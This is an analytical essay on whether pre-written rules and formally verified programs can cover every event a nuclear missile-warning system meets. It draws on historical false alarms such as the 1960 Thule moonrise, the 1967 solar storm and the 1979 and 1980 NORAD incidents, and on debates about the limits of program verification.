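# Can Rules Written in Advance Cover Every Event a Nuclear Warning System Will Meet?

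## How warning rules work and what it would mean for them to cover every event

A missile-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that lets a government learn within minutes that another state has fired missiles at it. The United States began building its network in earnest after 1957. That year, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the Soviet Union developed the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. In 1961 the Air Force finished a chain of radars to detect these missiles, and in the 1970s it added satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine. The Soviet Union built a similar network, and Russia runs one today.

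Every such network needs rules written in advance. Its sensors pick up thousands of hot or moving objects a year, and a crew with only minutes to act cannot invent a way to sort them on the spot. So engineers write programs that compare heat signatures with stored ones, and commanders write checklists for the people who read the screens. Both are warning rules. A warning rule is an instruction, fixed in advance, that turns what the sensors record into a verdict or an action, whether a program or a crew carries it out.

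After investigating two false alerts from one week of June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) granted in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a crew under real attack would need well-prepared checklists, but asked, "is it possible to develop checklists to cover every possible scenario"? In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987) raised a similar question about programs, asking how far people can codify their intentions in a computer so that it covers all circumstances. "Cover" can mean two different things here, and the difference is easier to see after following one signal through the system.

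### From launch to launch order

The clearest minute-by-minute account of the American procedure is *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), by Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command. Blair assumes that Russia has launched ICBMs and that the president wants to fire back before they land. The times in the table are his. NORAD is the joint US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, and STRATCOM (US Strategic Command) runs the nuclear forces.

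| Minutes after launch | What happens | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite registers the missile's hot plume and sends the data to the warning teams | Programs |
| 4 | The teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | People, to a fixed deadline |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach | A fixed rule that people carry out |
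| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options | A person, choosing among prepared plans |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Programs, with people confirming |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | One person |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order and proves his identity by code; crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | Crew procedure |
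| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos | A programmed sequence |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | |

Hart and Goldwater describe satellites that compare a heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and they add that other phenomena in the air and on the ground give similar signatures. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how close a match must be. A loose threshold swamps the crews with irrelevant reports, while a strict one may miss a missile. STRATCOM acknowledged this trade-off in a 2011 instruction on missile warning, since released in redacted form, writing that it can be adjusted but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hayes (2026) goes through the instruction clause by clause in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. STRATCOM uses the same satellites for two audiences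 but sets the trade-off differently for each. Troops overseas who face short-range missiles get the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, while warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous".

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a naval officer's thesis on the warning system of her day (Marsh, 1985), gives 30 seconds for a "quick look" report that something may be a launch, another 90 for the launch point and direction, and then about 30 for the computers to label it threat or no threat. The written definition of a threat in the 2011 instruction includes any missile that could endanger North America, the sea within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. A radar may then confirm the satellite's detection. The requirement that two sensors using different physics agree is called dual phenomenology. Marsh expected the radar detection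 three to seven minutes after the label. Blair puts it at ten to fifteen minutes after launch, so the president's briefing would begin before the radars could contribute.

Many people become involved at the conference stage. Hart and Goldwater list three levels: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference that adds senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference that includes the president. Much of the work is gathering evidence beyond what the screen shows. According to Marsh, one NORAD centre telephones the sensor sites, another checks the object against the more than 4,000 then known to be in orbit, and others report on solar activity and intelligence. Her NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983 total 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened a missile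 attack conference. The meetings can be short. In March 1980, according to a White House record at the National Security Archive, officers opened a threat assessment conference on two Soviet missiles and closed it five minutes later, after learning that both had landed in Kamchatka.

Forces may go on alert before anyone has finished assessing the warning. In 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of missile attack. When a failed chip put false missile counts on his display on June 3, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although NORAD's own staff saw no launch. Afterwards the Air Force changed the instruction, so that under most conditions the officer first compares NORAD's data with the feed straight from the sensors. The officer on June 3 was a human in the chain, but he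 was carrying out a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the 2022 US nuclear policy review applied the phrase "human in the loop" to every action critical to a presidential decision. The phrase does not specify how much judgement the human exercises. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current practice, in which, roughly, programs still do the detecting and tracking and people do the interpreting.

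Estimates of how long the president has to decide depend on when the count starts and stops. Marsh found 14 to 21 minutes in an ICBM attack, counting from NORAD's assessment and allowing only three to six minutes for an order to get missiles out of their silos. Blair leaves about seven, because he subtracts the time it takes to find and brief the president and allows ten minutes or so for the order and the salvo. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) cites analysts who likewise estimate less than ten. The shorter figures are probably the better guide, since Marsh allowed about a minute for the whole conference that brings the president in. Even her method gives only zero to three minutes for missiles fired from submarines off the coast.

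### Launch on warning

The decision must be made in minutes only because the president may want to fire before the warheads land. Borning defines launch on warning as launching retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence that enemy missiles are on the way, before any of them has detonated. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is positive proof of it. The argument for launching early is that missiles have become accurate enough to threaten silos and command centres, which cannot move, so a government that waits may lose them. Submarines at sea do not have this problem.

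Marsh used "launch on warning" for firing on one kind of sensor, with low confidence, and "launch under attack" for firing after two kinds agree. Other writers draw the line elsewhere, as Borning notes, but both of Marsh's policies fire on sensor evidence alone. Six false indications had led to threat assessment conferences in six years, so under the low-confidence policy an accidental war might come after as little as a year, if the president acted on the first one. For the stricter policy, she calculated how often two independent false alarms, arriving at a combined rate of one a year, would fall within 27 minutes of each other, and got about once in 19,000 years. That figure depends on the alarms being independent. A single event that misled both kinds of sensor, or a fault in equipment that handles the data from both, would produce both alarms at once, and her formula does not estimate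 how often that happens.

The United States keeps launch on warning as an option, but nothing requires a president to use it, so no American rule leads directly from a signal to a launch. Defenders of the present posture stress the president's freedom to choose in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, while critics answer that having the option at all leaves only minutes for the decision and invites miscalculation. Rules do determine much of what the president learns and when, including whether anyone wakes him.

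### Total rule sets and adequate ones

An event is something that happens in the world, such as a missile launch, a moonrise or a broken cable. A signal is what the sensors record of it. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body descending from low orbit, and the system reported a submarine-launched missile and gave a point of impact. The event was falling debris, but an attack could have produced the same signal.

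The designers of a warning system work from a scenario library, the list of kinds of event for which they wrote rules and ran tests. It includes the stored signatures of Soviet missiles and the sources of noise listed in STRATCOM's instruction, such as the aurora, solar glare and catalogued satellites. If the library is complete, the system operates in a closed world. Chess is a closed world because its rules fix every legal move. In an open world, kinds of event that are not in the library may occur.

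An unforeseen event is missing from the list because the designers did not think of it. It is also unforeseeable if nobody could have thought of it with the knowledge of the time. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. The designers had not foreseen this, but more careful designers, or more of them, could have, since astronomers publish the times of moonrise years ahead. An echo from an atmospheric effect that no physicist had yet described would have been unforeseeable, however careful the designers were.

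Now the two senses of "cover". A rule set is total if it returns some verdict for every possible signal. It is adequate if its verdict is acceptable for every event that occurs. Totality costs almost nothing, as a toy example shows:

1. If satellites and radars both show missiles heading for North America, report an attack.
2. If only the satellites show a launch, call a conference.
3. Otherwise, report nothing.

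Every signal falls under one of these lines, so the set is total. The third line alone would also be total if its first word were removed. If only a radar shows objects coming over the horizon, the third line applies and the system gives no warning. That is correct if the radar is detecting the moon, but if a real attack was launched while the satellites were out of action, the same line produces a missed attack, the failure to report an attack that is happening. Blair thinks that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, in which case the rules would have no signal to apply to except the ordinary quiet.

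Let *s*(*e*) be the signal that event *e* leaves, and let *r* be the rule set, which assigns verdicts to signals. The set is total if *r* gives a verdict for every signal the sensors can produce, which a programmer can check by reading the rules. It is adequate if *r*(*s*(*e*)) is acceptable for every *e* that happens. A programmer can't check this from the rules alone, because it also depends on the events. Neither property implies the other. For example, a set with gaps is still adequate if the signals it omits never arise. If two events leave the same signal but require opposite verdicts, no rule set that works only from that signal can be adequate. A person who sees only that signal has the same problem. NORAD's officers get around this by telephoning the radar site for more information.

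STRATCOM's definition of an error combines breaking the written rules with being wrong about the event. For the units that report missiles to troops overseas, a "false report" is one that fails the written release criteria or concerns an event that never occurred. An operator who follows the criteria perfectly can still report a missile that does not exist.

### The argument and the reply

The case against relying on such rules has four premises.

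1. Nobody can list in advance every kind of event that can reach the sensors.
2. A rule is right only where its authors drew the distinctions that matter.
3. One wrong verdict can be catastrophic.
4. Judgement in the moment handles unforeseen events better than rules do.

So, the argument concludes, governments cannot leave nuclear warning and launch to rules written in advance.

The first premise is, in effect, that a worldwide sensor network operates in an open world. That alone doesn't show that rules will give wrong verdicts, since a rule may handle an event its writers never imagined, as the toy set handled the moon. The premise about distinctions connects the open world to wrong verdicts, but it should be weakened to allow that a rule can be right outside the distinctions its writers drew, though only by luck or because a catch-all line happens to suit the case. The premise about catastrophe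 explains why relying on luck is unacceptable. It applies directly to launch but only indirectly to warning, where a false report usually leads only to a conference. Without the premise about judgement, the argument would show only that rules are fallible, which is no reason to prefer people, who may be worse and may have only seven minutes to decide.

The main reply is that a rule set can respond acceptably to an event without recognising it. On this view, some events will always be missing from the list, but it is enough to have good coverage of the events designers can foresee and a conservative default for everything else. The default is a catch-all rule chosen because its worst outcome is the least bad.

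The strength of that reply depends on which decision the default governs. "Report nothing" is a poor default for a warning crew, because a crew that followed it during a real attack would fail to give warning. "Do not launch" is a much better default for a country whose submarines could still retaliate after an attack.

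## Events that early missile-warning systems were not built to expect

According to Premise 1, nobody can list in advance every kind of event that can reach the sensors. A fair test is to compare the events that a warning system's builders wrote down in advance with the events its sensors later met. This is possible for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the chain of radars that the US Air Force built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole.

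The Air Force set out its requirement for a missile-warning network in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the Air Defense Command, the network was to aim for 100 per cent reliability, work in any weather, resist jamming and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. RCA, the main contractor, probably had a longer list of false-alarm sources by the time it finished the first station, at Thule in Greenland, but if so, the list was still incomplete. Thule began operating on 1 October 1960, and over the next ten months or so the network raised false alarms caused by the moon, passing vehicles, its own maintenance equipment and satellites, though Ray mentions none caused by a meteor.

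### The moon over Thule

Thule had four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, which sent out radio pulses in two fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile from Siberia would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer could estimate the missile's path and point of impact from the radar's readings.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo. An object 2,500 nautical miles away, about the limit of these antennas, returns an echo in 0.03 seconds. The moon is 240,000 miles away and takes 2.6 seconds, more than eighty times as long, so it ought to be easy to rule out. But a simple pulse radar doesn't wait 2.6 seconds between pulses. It sends a new one as soon as an echo from the farthest target of interest has had time to return, and it times each echo from the latest pulse. By the time an echo arrives from the moon, the clock has restarted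 dozens of times. If *t* is the true delay, *T* the interval between pulses and *c* the speed of light, the radar reports a distance of

(*c*/2) × (*t* mod *T*)

where *t* mod *T* is the time left over after subtracting as many whole intervals as fit into *t*. Suppose *T* is 0.035 seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration. Seventy-four intervals fit into 2.6 seconds, leaving 0.01 seconds, and the moon appears to be about 930 miles away.

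The rules assumed that any object that returned a detectable echo was within range, which had been a safe assumption with weaker radars. According to the *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961) by ODDR&E, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, a radar echo from the moon had been remarkable only a few years before. High-powered transmitters, which the missile defence programme had itself paid for, then made moon echoes so numerous and powerful that engineers had to screen them out. A moon echo strong enough to set off an alarm was new in 1960, and the people building the warning system had made it possible.

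On 5 October 1960, Ray writes, the rising moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. The radar detected something crossing the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. That is very slow for a missile, whose whole flight from the Soviet Union to the United States would last 33 to 46 minutes. No impact predictions followed, and the staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a secret history prepared by a defence institute for the Pentagon in 1975, and add that Strategic Air Command (SAC) also treated the alarm as false. An investigation then confirmed that the echoes had come from the moon, and engineers changed the system to keep such echoes out of the computer. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, later opened an essay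 on program correctness with this alarm.

NORAD's staff could reject the alarm without knowing about the moon because they expected a real attack to come with predicted points of impact. This general expectation worked on an event that nobody had put in the scenario library. That is good evidence for the main reply to the argument, that a system can respond acceptably to something it does not recognise, but it is only one case. The rocket body that fell past the Mount Hebo radar in 1979 did produce a predicted point of impact, so the same expectation would not have led staff to reject that alarm.

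### How the story grew

The popular version of that day is much more frightening. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* and in Commonplace Facts (2025), the radar shows nearly a thousand missiles coming from Siberia. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles, and a press report published a little over a year after the event, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, describes one.

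Neither Ray nor Wainstein and colleagues give any number of missiles. A thousand is also implausible. Ray cites intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a hundred ICBMs by 1960, so a display showing ten times that many would have been reason to distrust it.

The other famous claim is that the computers were 99.9 percent certain of an attack. Wright (2015) repeats it in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, but notes that accounts disagree about whether the people in charge were calm or close to panic. Ray gives an alarm level but no percentage, and Wainstein and colleagues give neither. The percentage most likely began as someone's paraphrase of level five, since the top reading on a scale is easily described as near certainty. Even if NORAD did define level five that way, the percentage would show only what the designers meant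 by the reading, which the people who saw it didn't believe.

Some retellings contain checkable errors. *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a chronology by the Danish peace academy Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a popular book in which a Greenland radar named White Alice detects the swarm, aircraft scramble and crews fuel missiles. White Alice was a communications network in Alaska. Today I Found Out describes NORAD's commander watching from inside Cheyenne Mountain, but the operations centre was then in a windowless three-storey building on an air base.

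Time's *Reaching for the Moon* is harder to dismiss because it dates from within a few years of the event. It is a profile of Brainerd Holmes, who had worked on BMEWS before moving to the US moon programme. It describes "a frantic flap", with bombers poised on the runways, until Holmes was woken at home and worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. The 1961 press report also describes SAC responding quickly. Some bases may well have reacted, and Ray was writing for one of the commands involved, so he had a reason to make the day sound orderly. Wainstein and colleagues had less reason to do so, since they were writing for officials with clearances. How people felt in the operations centre is uncertain. Only Ray's history has the alarm reaching the top level, but in both histories the commands rejected it.

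### Vehicles, satellites and trawlers

The next false alarms at Thule came from electrical noise. Ray reports that investigators traced it to vehicles driving near the antennas and to the signal generators that technicians used to service the receivers. Under the rules, a signal in the radar's receivers counted as an echo from something in the sky. The staff could easily check for noise because it appeared in only one of the radar's two fans, and a missile should cross both. The Air Force put suppression kits on the vehicles and confined the signal generators to shielded rooms.

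Satellites and their fragments passed that check because they crossed both fans. They set off alarms at Thule and at the second station, in Alaska, until July 1961, when engineers installed a modification to keep satellite data from triggering alarms. The 1957 requirement was written when almost nothing was in orbit. By early 1961 there were enough objects in orbit to confuse specialists. ODDR&E describes the excitement, some months earlier, over a "strange" satellite that turned out to be part of the American Discoverer V.

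Thule also ran without a tracking radar for most of its first year. The original design paired the fixed antennas with tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms from errors like these. Budget limits delayed the trackers, and Thule got its first in July 1961.

Fishing trawlers cut the submarine cables that carried warning data from the radars. The planners hadn't needed to foresee trawlers, because they had planned for the loss of a cable from any cause. Each station was to have two separate routes to Colorado. From Thule, the second route was a radio link that bounced signals off the lower atmosphere, but it became fully operational only in September 1961, almost a year after the station opened. A lost connection matters because it can look like the start of an attack. In November 1961, a communications failure led SAC to send its bomber crews to their aircraft.

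### The solar storm of May 1967

By the mid-1960s the Air Force had spent years preparing BMEWS for enemy jamming. It had fitted each station with a noise monitor and ordered more equipment to resist jamming. On 23 May 1967 all three stations appeared to be jammed at once. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of the warning radars as a potential act of war, and SAC readied additional bombers.

The cause was the sun. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what happened from observatory records and the memories of people who were there, some of whom co-wrote the paper. That day a group of sunspots produced three flares in quick succession, with record-breaking radio noise. An observatory in Massachusetts measured 373,000 solar flux units at 606 megahertz. A burst of about 1,000 units may be enough to interfere with a modern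 mobile phone mast that faces the sun. Nobody was measuring at 440 megahertz, the frequency of the BMEWS radars, but Knipp and colleagues think it virtually certain that the noise was extreme at that frequency too. The sun was low in the sky and in view of all three stations, and Thule's antennas were especially well placed to receive the noise.

The rule applied here, partly doctrine and partly habit, was that noise strong enough to degrade every warning radar came from an enemy transmitter. The Air Force had set up a solar forecasting unit at NORAD in 1965, and its observers had been predicting a major storm for five days. According to CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert*, when the NORAD command post asked about significant solar activity, the forecaster on duty, Arnold Snyder, answered, "Yes, half the sun has blown away." The forecasters persuaded NORAD that the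 sun was the likely cause, and the bombers stayed on the ground.

It is unclear how close this came to disaster. Several observatories and a satellite measured the solar activity, but the account of the military response rests largely on recollections and on memorial tributes to the unit's commander. EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* notes that no detailed accounts survive of what each bomber base did. Knipp told CBS News that she could not say whether the country had been on the verge of disaster or whether cooler heads had prevailed all along.

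The storm was also disrupting SAC's radio links to its aircraft. Knipp and colleagues argue that if the bombers had taken off, SAC might have found it difficult or impossible to call them back. The same storm had degraded both the sensors and SAC's means of correcting a mistake caused by them. Marsh's 19,000-year estimate leaves out this kind of dependence. Better knowledge of the sun has not eliminated the problem. In July 2002, during another burst of solar radio noise, a NORAD radar reported "multiple inbounds", meaning incoming objects.

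### Test data and a failed chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, shows that software simulating an attack was running on NORAD's computers to test them, and its output passed into the live warning display. Nobody established how, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the exact failure could not be reproduced. He told the Air Force he was unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both. UPI (2019) repeats the usual but incorrect account that a lieutenant colonel had put a war-games tape into the wrong machine.

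The procedures relied on the live display showing only sensor data, and the staff found the error by asking the sensors' operators directly. NORAD officers said afterwards that they had thought almost from the start that a false alarm was very probable. That assessment took time to reach others, and ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, recounts in his memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard in one call that 250 missiles were coming and in the next that there were 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and the numbers may have been misremembered.

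NORAD's own officials had foreseen the danger behind this alarm, which was running tests on the live computers. They had asked for a separate machine, but there wasn't enough money for one.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980, which sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. A NORAD computer sent routine messages to SAC and the Pentagon that included the number of missiles detected, normally 000. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Anyone reading them had to assume that the numbers matched what the sensors had detected. As in 1979, the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and that ended the alert. However, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had already determined that the warning was false, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

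Engineers then ran the computers for three days to find the fault. On 6 June they reproduced it, which sent SAC's crews to their aircraft again. In July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, reported to Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The repairs included the separate test computer that NORAD had wanted before 1979. Brown still warned Carter to expect that an unrelated malfunction would one day cause another false alert.

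### What someone could have foreseen

| Event | Kind | Could someone have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonrise, 1960 | Natural | Yes. Radar engineers had already received echoes from the moon |
| Vehicles and signal generators, 1960–61 | Technical | Yes. Both were at the station every day |
| Satellites and fragments, 1961 | Technical | Yes, by extrapolating from Sputnik, but hardly any existed in 1957 |
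| Trawlers cutting cables, about 1961 | Human | Yes. The planned second route allowed for a lost cable |
| Solar radio burst, 1967 | Natural | Yes. Radar crews had mistaken the sun for enemy jamming in the Second World War |
| Test data on the live display, 1979 | Technical and human | Yes. NORAD had asked for a separate computer |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Technical | Yes. Electronic parts wear out |

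Nothing in the table was unforeseeable. Satellite debris comes closest because it was a new kind of object, but a month after Sputnik anyone could have guessed that there would be more. The record does not support the strong version of premise 1, that nature or technology keeps producing events no one could have imagined. The Soviet false alarm of 1983, caused by sunlight on clouds, was also foreseeable. ODDR&E had written 22 years earlier that infrared satellites would have to distinguish missiles from "other radiating objects such as clouds".

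The weaker version is well supported. "Foreseeable by someone" is a low bar. The knowledge that would have prevented these alarms was spread among radio astronomers, vehicle mechanics, fishermen and a budget office. To use it, the designers would have had to pick out in advance, from everything those people knew, the few facts that would matter to this radar. Those facts are easy to identify in hindsight. In 1967, people with the relevant knowledge were already at NORAD and had predicted the storm, but they still had to persuade the commanders.

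The record is also lopsided because it includes only events that set off an alarm. If some condition in those years had left the radars unable to detect a missile, the failure would have gone unrecorded, since with no missiles coming, the radars would have looked as if they were working.

Premise 1, that nobody can list every kind of event, is false in one sense, because a list with broad enough categories can cover everything. Planners who listed "the cable fails" covered trawlers, icebergs and saboteurs without ever picturing a trawler, and they had the right remedy because switching to the other route suits every cause. "Noise in all the radars" is just as broad, but it covers both an enemy transmitter and the sun, which call for opposite responses. Nobody managed to list events finely enough to separate the ones that needed different verdicts.

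Premise 1 can therefore be defended as the claim that no list the builders of these systems made was complete at the level of detail the systems' verdicts required. Some kinds of event, such as satellite debris, did not exist until after the builders had written the list. Others, such as a strong moon echo or simulated missiles on a live screen, arose because they had built the system.

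## Why proving the program correct does not settle the matter

One way to make a warning program safer is to prove that it contains no mistakes, which is the aim of program verification, a branch of computer science. The US Defense Department spent many millions of dollars on it in the ten years to 1985. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) argued that such a proof would not have helped in 1960, when the rising moon set off the alarm from Thule. A proof compares a program only with what its designers wrote down, and they had not thought of the moon.

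### Smith's argument

A programmer first decides how to describe the problem. For a traffic light, the description might include how long a vehicle takes to cross the junction and how much metal it contains, since metal detectors under the road trigger the change of signal. Smith calls such a description a model. The program contains no information about traffic beyond what is in the model.

Every model leaves things out. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger traffic-light detectors, and Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway across. He doesn't think designers could avoid such omissions by being thorough, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. But the light controls all the actual traffic, including vehicles its model doesn't account for. Similarly, a warning program calculates with a few properties of a radar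 echo, but a launch based on the result would destroy real cities.

A proof of correctness involves two texts. The specification states what the result must be, for example one milk delivery to each shop over the shortest total distance. The program states how to get that result, street by street. The proof shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Since the designers wrote both texts in terms of the same model, the proof can't reveal that the model is wrong. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement between program and specification "relative consistency", and he thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

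His example is a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification says that, given *C*, the program must return *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and *C*, and the proof is still valid because 1 × *C* = *C*. The programmer then adds to the specification that neither factor may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it.

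One can take Smith's example further. If both factors must be whole numbers greater than 1, the answer for 14 is right, but 13 has no answer, so no program can meet the specification until it is revised to cover primes. After that, the specification needs no more revision. For whole numbers above 1, "produce two whole factors greater than 1, or report that there are none" is exactly what the programmer wanted, and nothing outside arithmetic can add a new case.

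Smith's other example is a contract for refrigerators, which could be revised with no obvious end. The buyer asks a supplier for an appliance that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses no more than 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will fail the temperature test if the customer runs a toaster inside it or unplugs it. To fix this, the buyer would have to describe the kitchen and the customer as well as the appliance. People who write contracts leave most of that to common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

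### A valid proof that fails on the moon

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a compact way to see where the surroundings enter a proof. Let *R* be the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world. Let *S* be the specification, which mentions only what the machine can sense or do. Let *E* be a set of statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The designers have succeeded if

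*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* together.

The Thule radar's distance measurement fits this pattern, with *t*, *T* and *c* (echo delay, pulse interval and speed of light) as before:

- *R*: the reported distance is the object's true distance, (*c*/2) × *t*.
- *S*: report *c*/2 multiplied by the time since the latest pulse, which is (*c*/2) × (*t* mod *T*).
- *E*: every detectable echo returns before the next pulse goes out, so *t* is less than *T*.

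The proof takes one line. If *t* is less than *T*, no whole interval fits into *t*, so *t* mod *T* equals *t*, and the reported distance is the true one. A computer could check this proof, and it holds for every missile within range. The moon's echo took far longer than one interval, so *E* was false. The program still met its specification and the proof was still valid, but the reported distance was wrong by more than 200,000 miles.

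The weak point is *E*, a claim about everything in the sky over Greenland that might return an echo. Jackson warns that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. His example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it was reliable only as long as the valve responded to the magnet.

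Smith saw no reason to believe that a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon. That is probably too pessimistic. A proof would have required someone to state *E* explicitly, as "every detectable echo returns before the next pulse", and a radio astronomer who read that might have objected. Smith also says that people often discover mistakes while trying to construct a proof. Martyn Thomas (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a system safety mailing list, says that formalising an informal specification can raise hundreds of questions for the customer, even for a medium-sized system. But he knows of nothing that guarantees that the requirements address the real problem, and he doubts that a guarantee is possible even in theory. Even with a proof, catching a false *E* depends on who reads it.

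Simulated attacks don't remove this dependence. Henry Thompson argues against automating launch on warning in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, and points out that a simulation repeats the specification it is supposed to test. Engineers who had left the moon out of *E* would have left it out of the simulator too.

### Ladkin's reply

Ladkin (1996) accepts in *Limiting Program Verification* that a proof does not in general guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering agrees. He objects to Smith's claim that the problem affects every program because every program rests on a model.

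Ladkin thinks Smith uses "model" for two different things. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a facsimile, a separate object that resembles the real aircraft only in some respects. A program that controls a patient's drug dose also needs a facsimile, a simplified patient, and Ladkin agrees that such a program may be impossible to prove correct. But a description can leave things out without being a facsimile. If he says that his jacket is red, the statement is no less true for omitting its size and buttons. A specification made of such statements can be incomplete and still true.

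He adds an argument that Bishop Berkeley made against a theory of perception usually credited to John Locke. If people perceived only ideas of objects and never the objects themselves, they could not tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, if designers had access only to their models, they could never find out whether a model fitted the world. They evidently can, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the world that bypasses the model. They can then sometimes describe the world directly in the specification, without the model.

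People can still prove some systems correct. Ladkin's examples are some purely mathematical programs, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and systems whose specifications contain only safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". To allow for hardware failure, he proves a weaker statement, "either the hardware has failed or the program does *P*". If the program then doesn't do *P*, the hardware has failed, and everyone knows to call a hardware engineer. That would have been useful to NORAD after the chip failure of June 1980. He treats operators similarly, with specifications of the form "if the crew follows its procedure, the system will do *P*". Such a specification is rigorous even if nobody can be sure that the crew will follow the procedure.

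Ladkin is right to reject Smith's general claim, because the finished factoring specification is a counterexample to it. Smith nearly concedes this when he calls the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. Ladkin's account of abstraction also locates the error at Thule more precisely than Smith's does. The statement "An echo arrived soon after the latest pulse" was true on the day of the moonrise, though incomplete, and the false statement was the general one that began with "every".

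His argument from Berkeley is less useful for warning systems. It shows that designers can compare their assumptions with the world, but not which comparisons they need to make. At Thule, they did not check their assumptions against the moon.

Safety properties differ in how much a proof must assume about the outside world. "Never send the launch signal unless a valid code has arrived" refers only to things the machine can register, so proving it requires almost no such assumptions. "Never launch unless the attack is real" has the same form, but the machine can't observe directly whether an attack is real, so any proof needs an *E* that links real attacks to what the sensors record. Smith had noticed that designers who want a proof tend to move from the second kind of statement to the first. They prove that the system will raise the voltage on a line, when people wanted it to launch only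 if the attack is real.

Ladkin and Smith reach similar conclusions about missile warning. Ladkin calls requirements "the logical weak point" and names the missile early-warning system as a case in which the match between what users intend and what the system does "may not be precisely ascertained". He thinks this is because requirements are hard to get right, with or without computers, while Smith thinks models are the cause. Neither offers a way to prove *E*.

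### What cheaper proofs have changed

In 1985 people could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, while planners estimated that the proposed American missile defence system would need at least ten million. Smith treated this gap as a separate obstacle, and Ladkin took no position on whether it would close. AI systems that write both code and proofs have since narrowed it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) presents formally verified versions of 500 programming tasks from a standard benchmark, each developed from a solution known to be correct.

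Verification found real mistakes in that work, about a quarter of which the benchmark's hidden tests had missed. AI agents also solved many more tasks when given a correct specification. They gained nothing from writing their own, because their specifications left out part of the required behaviour.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a present-day counterpart of Smith's factoring program. AI agents wrote security software and proved that it met its specification. One routine, for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only at the scheme's smallest setting. The routine passed every proof, and it passed the tests at the smallest setting. Tests at the larger settings exposed the error because their correct answers were known in advance.

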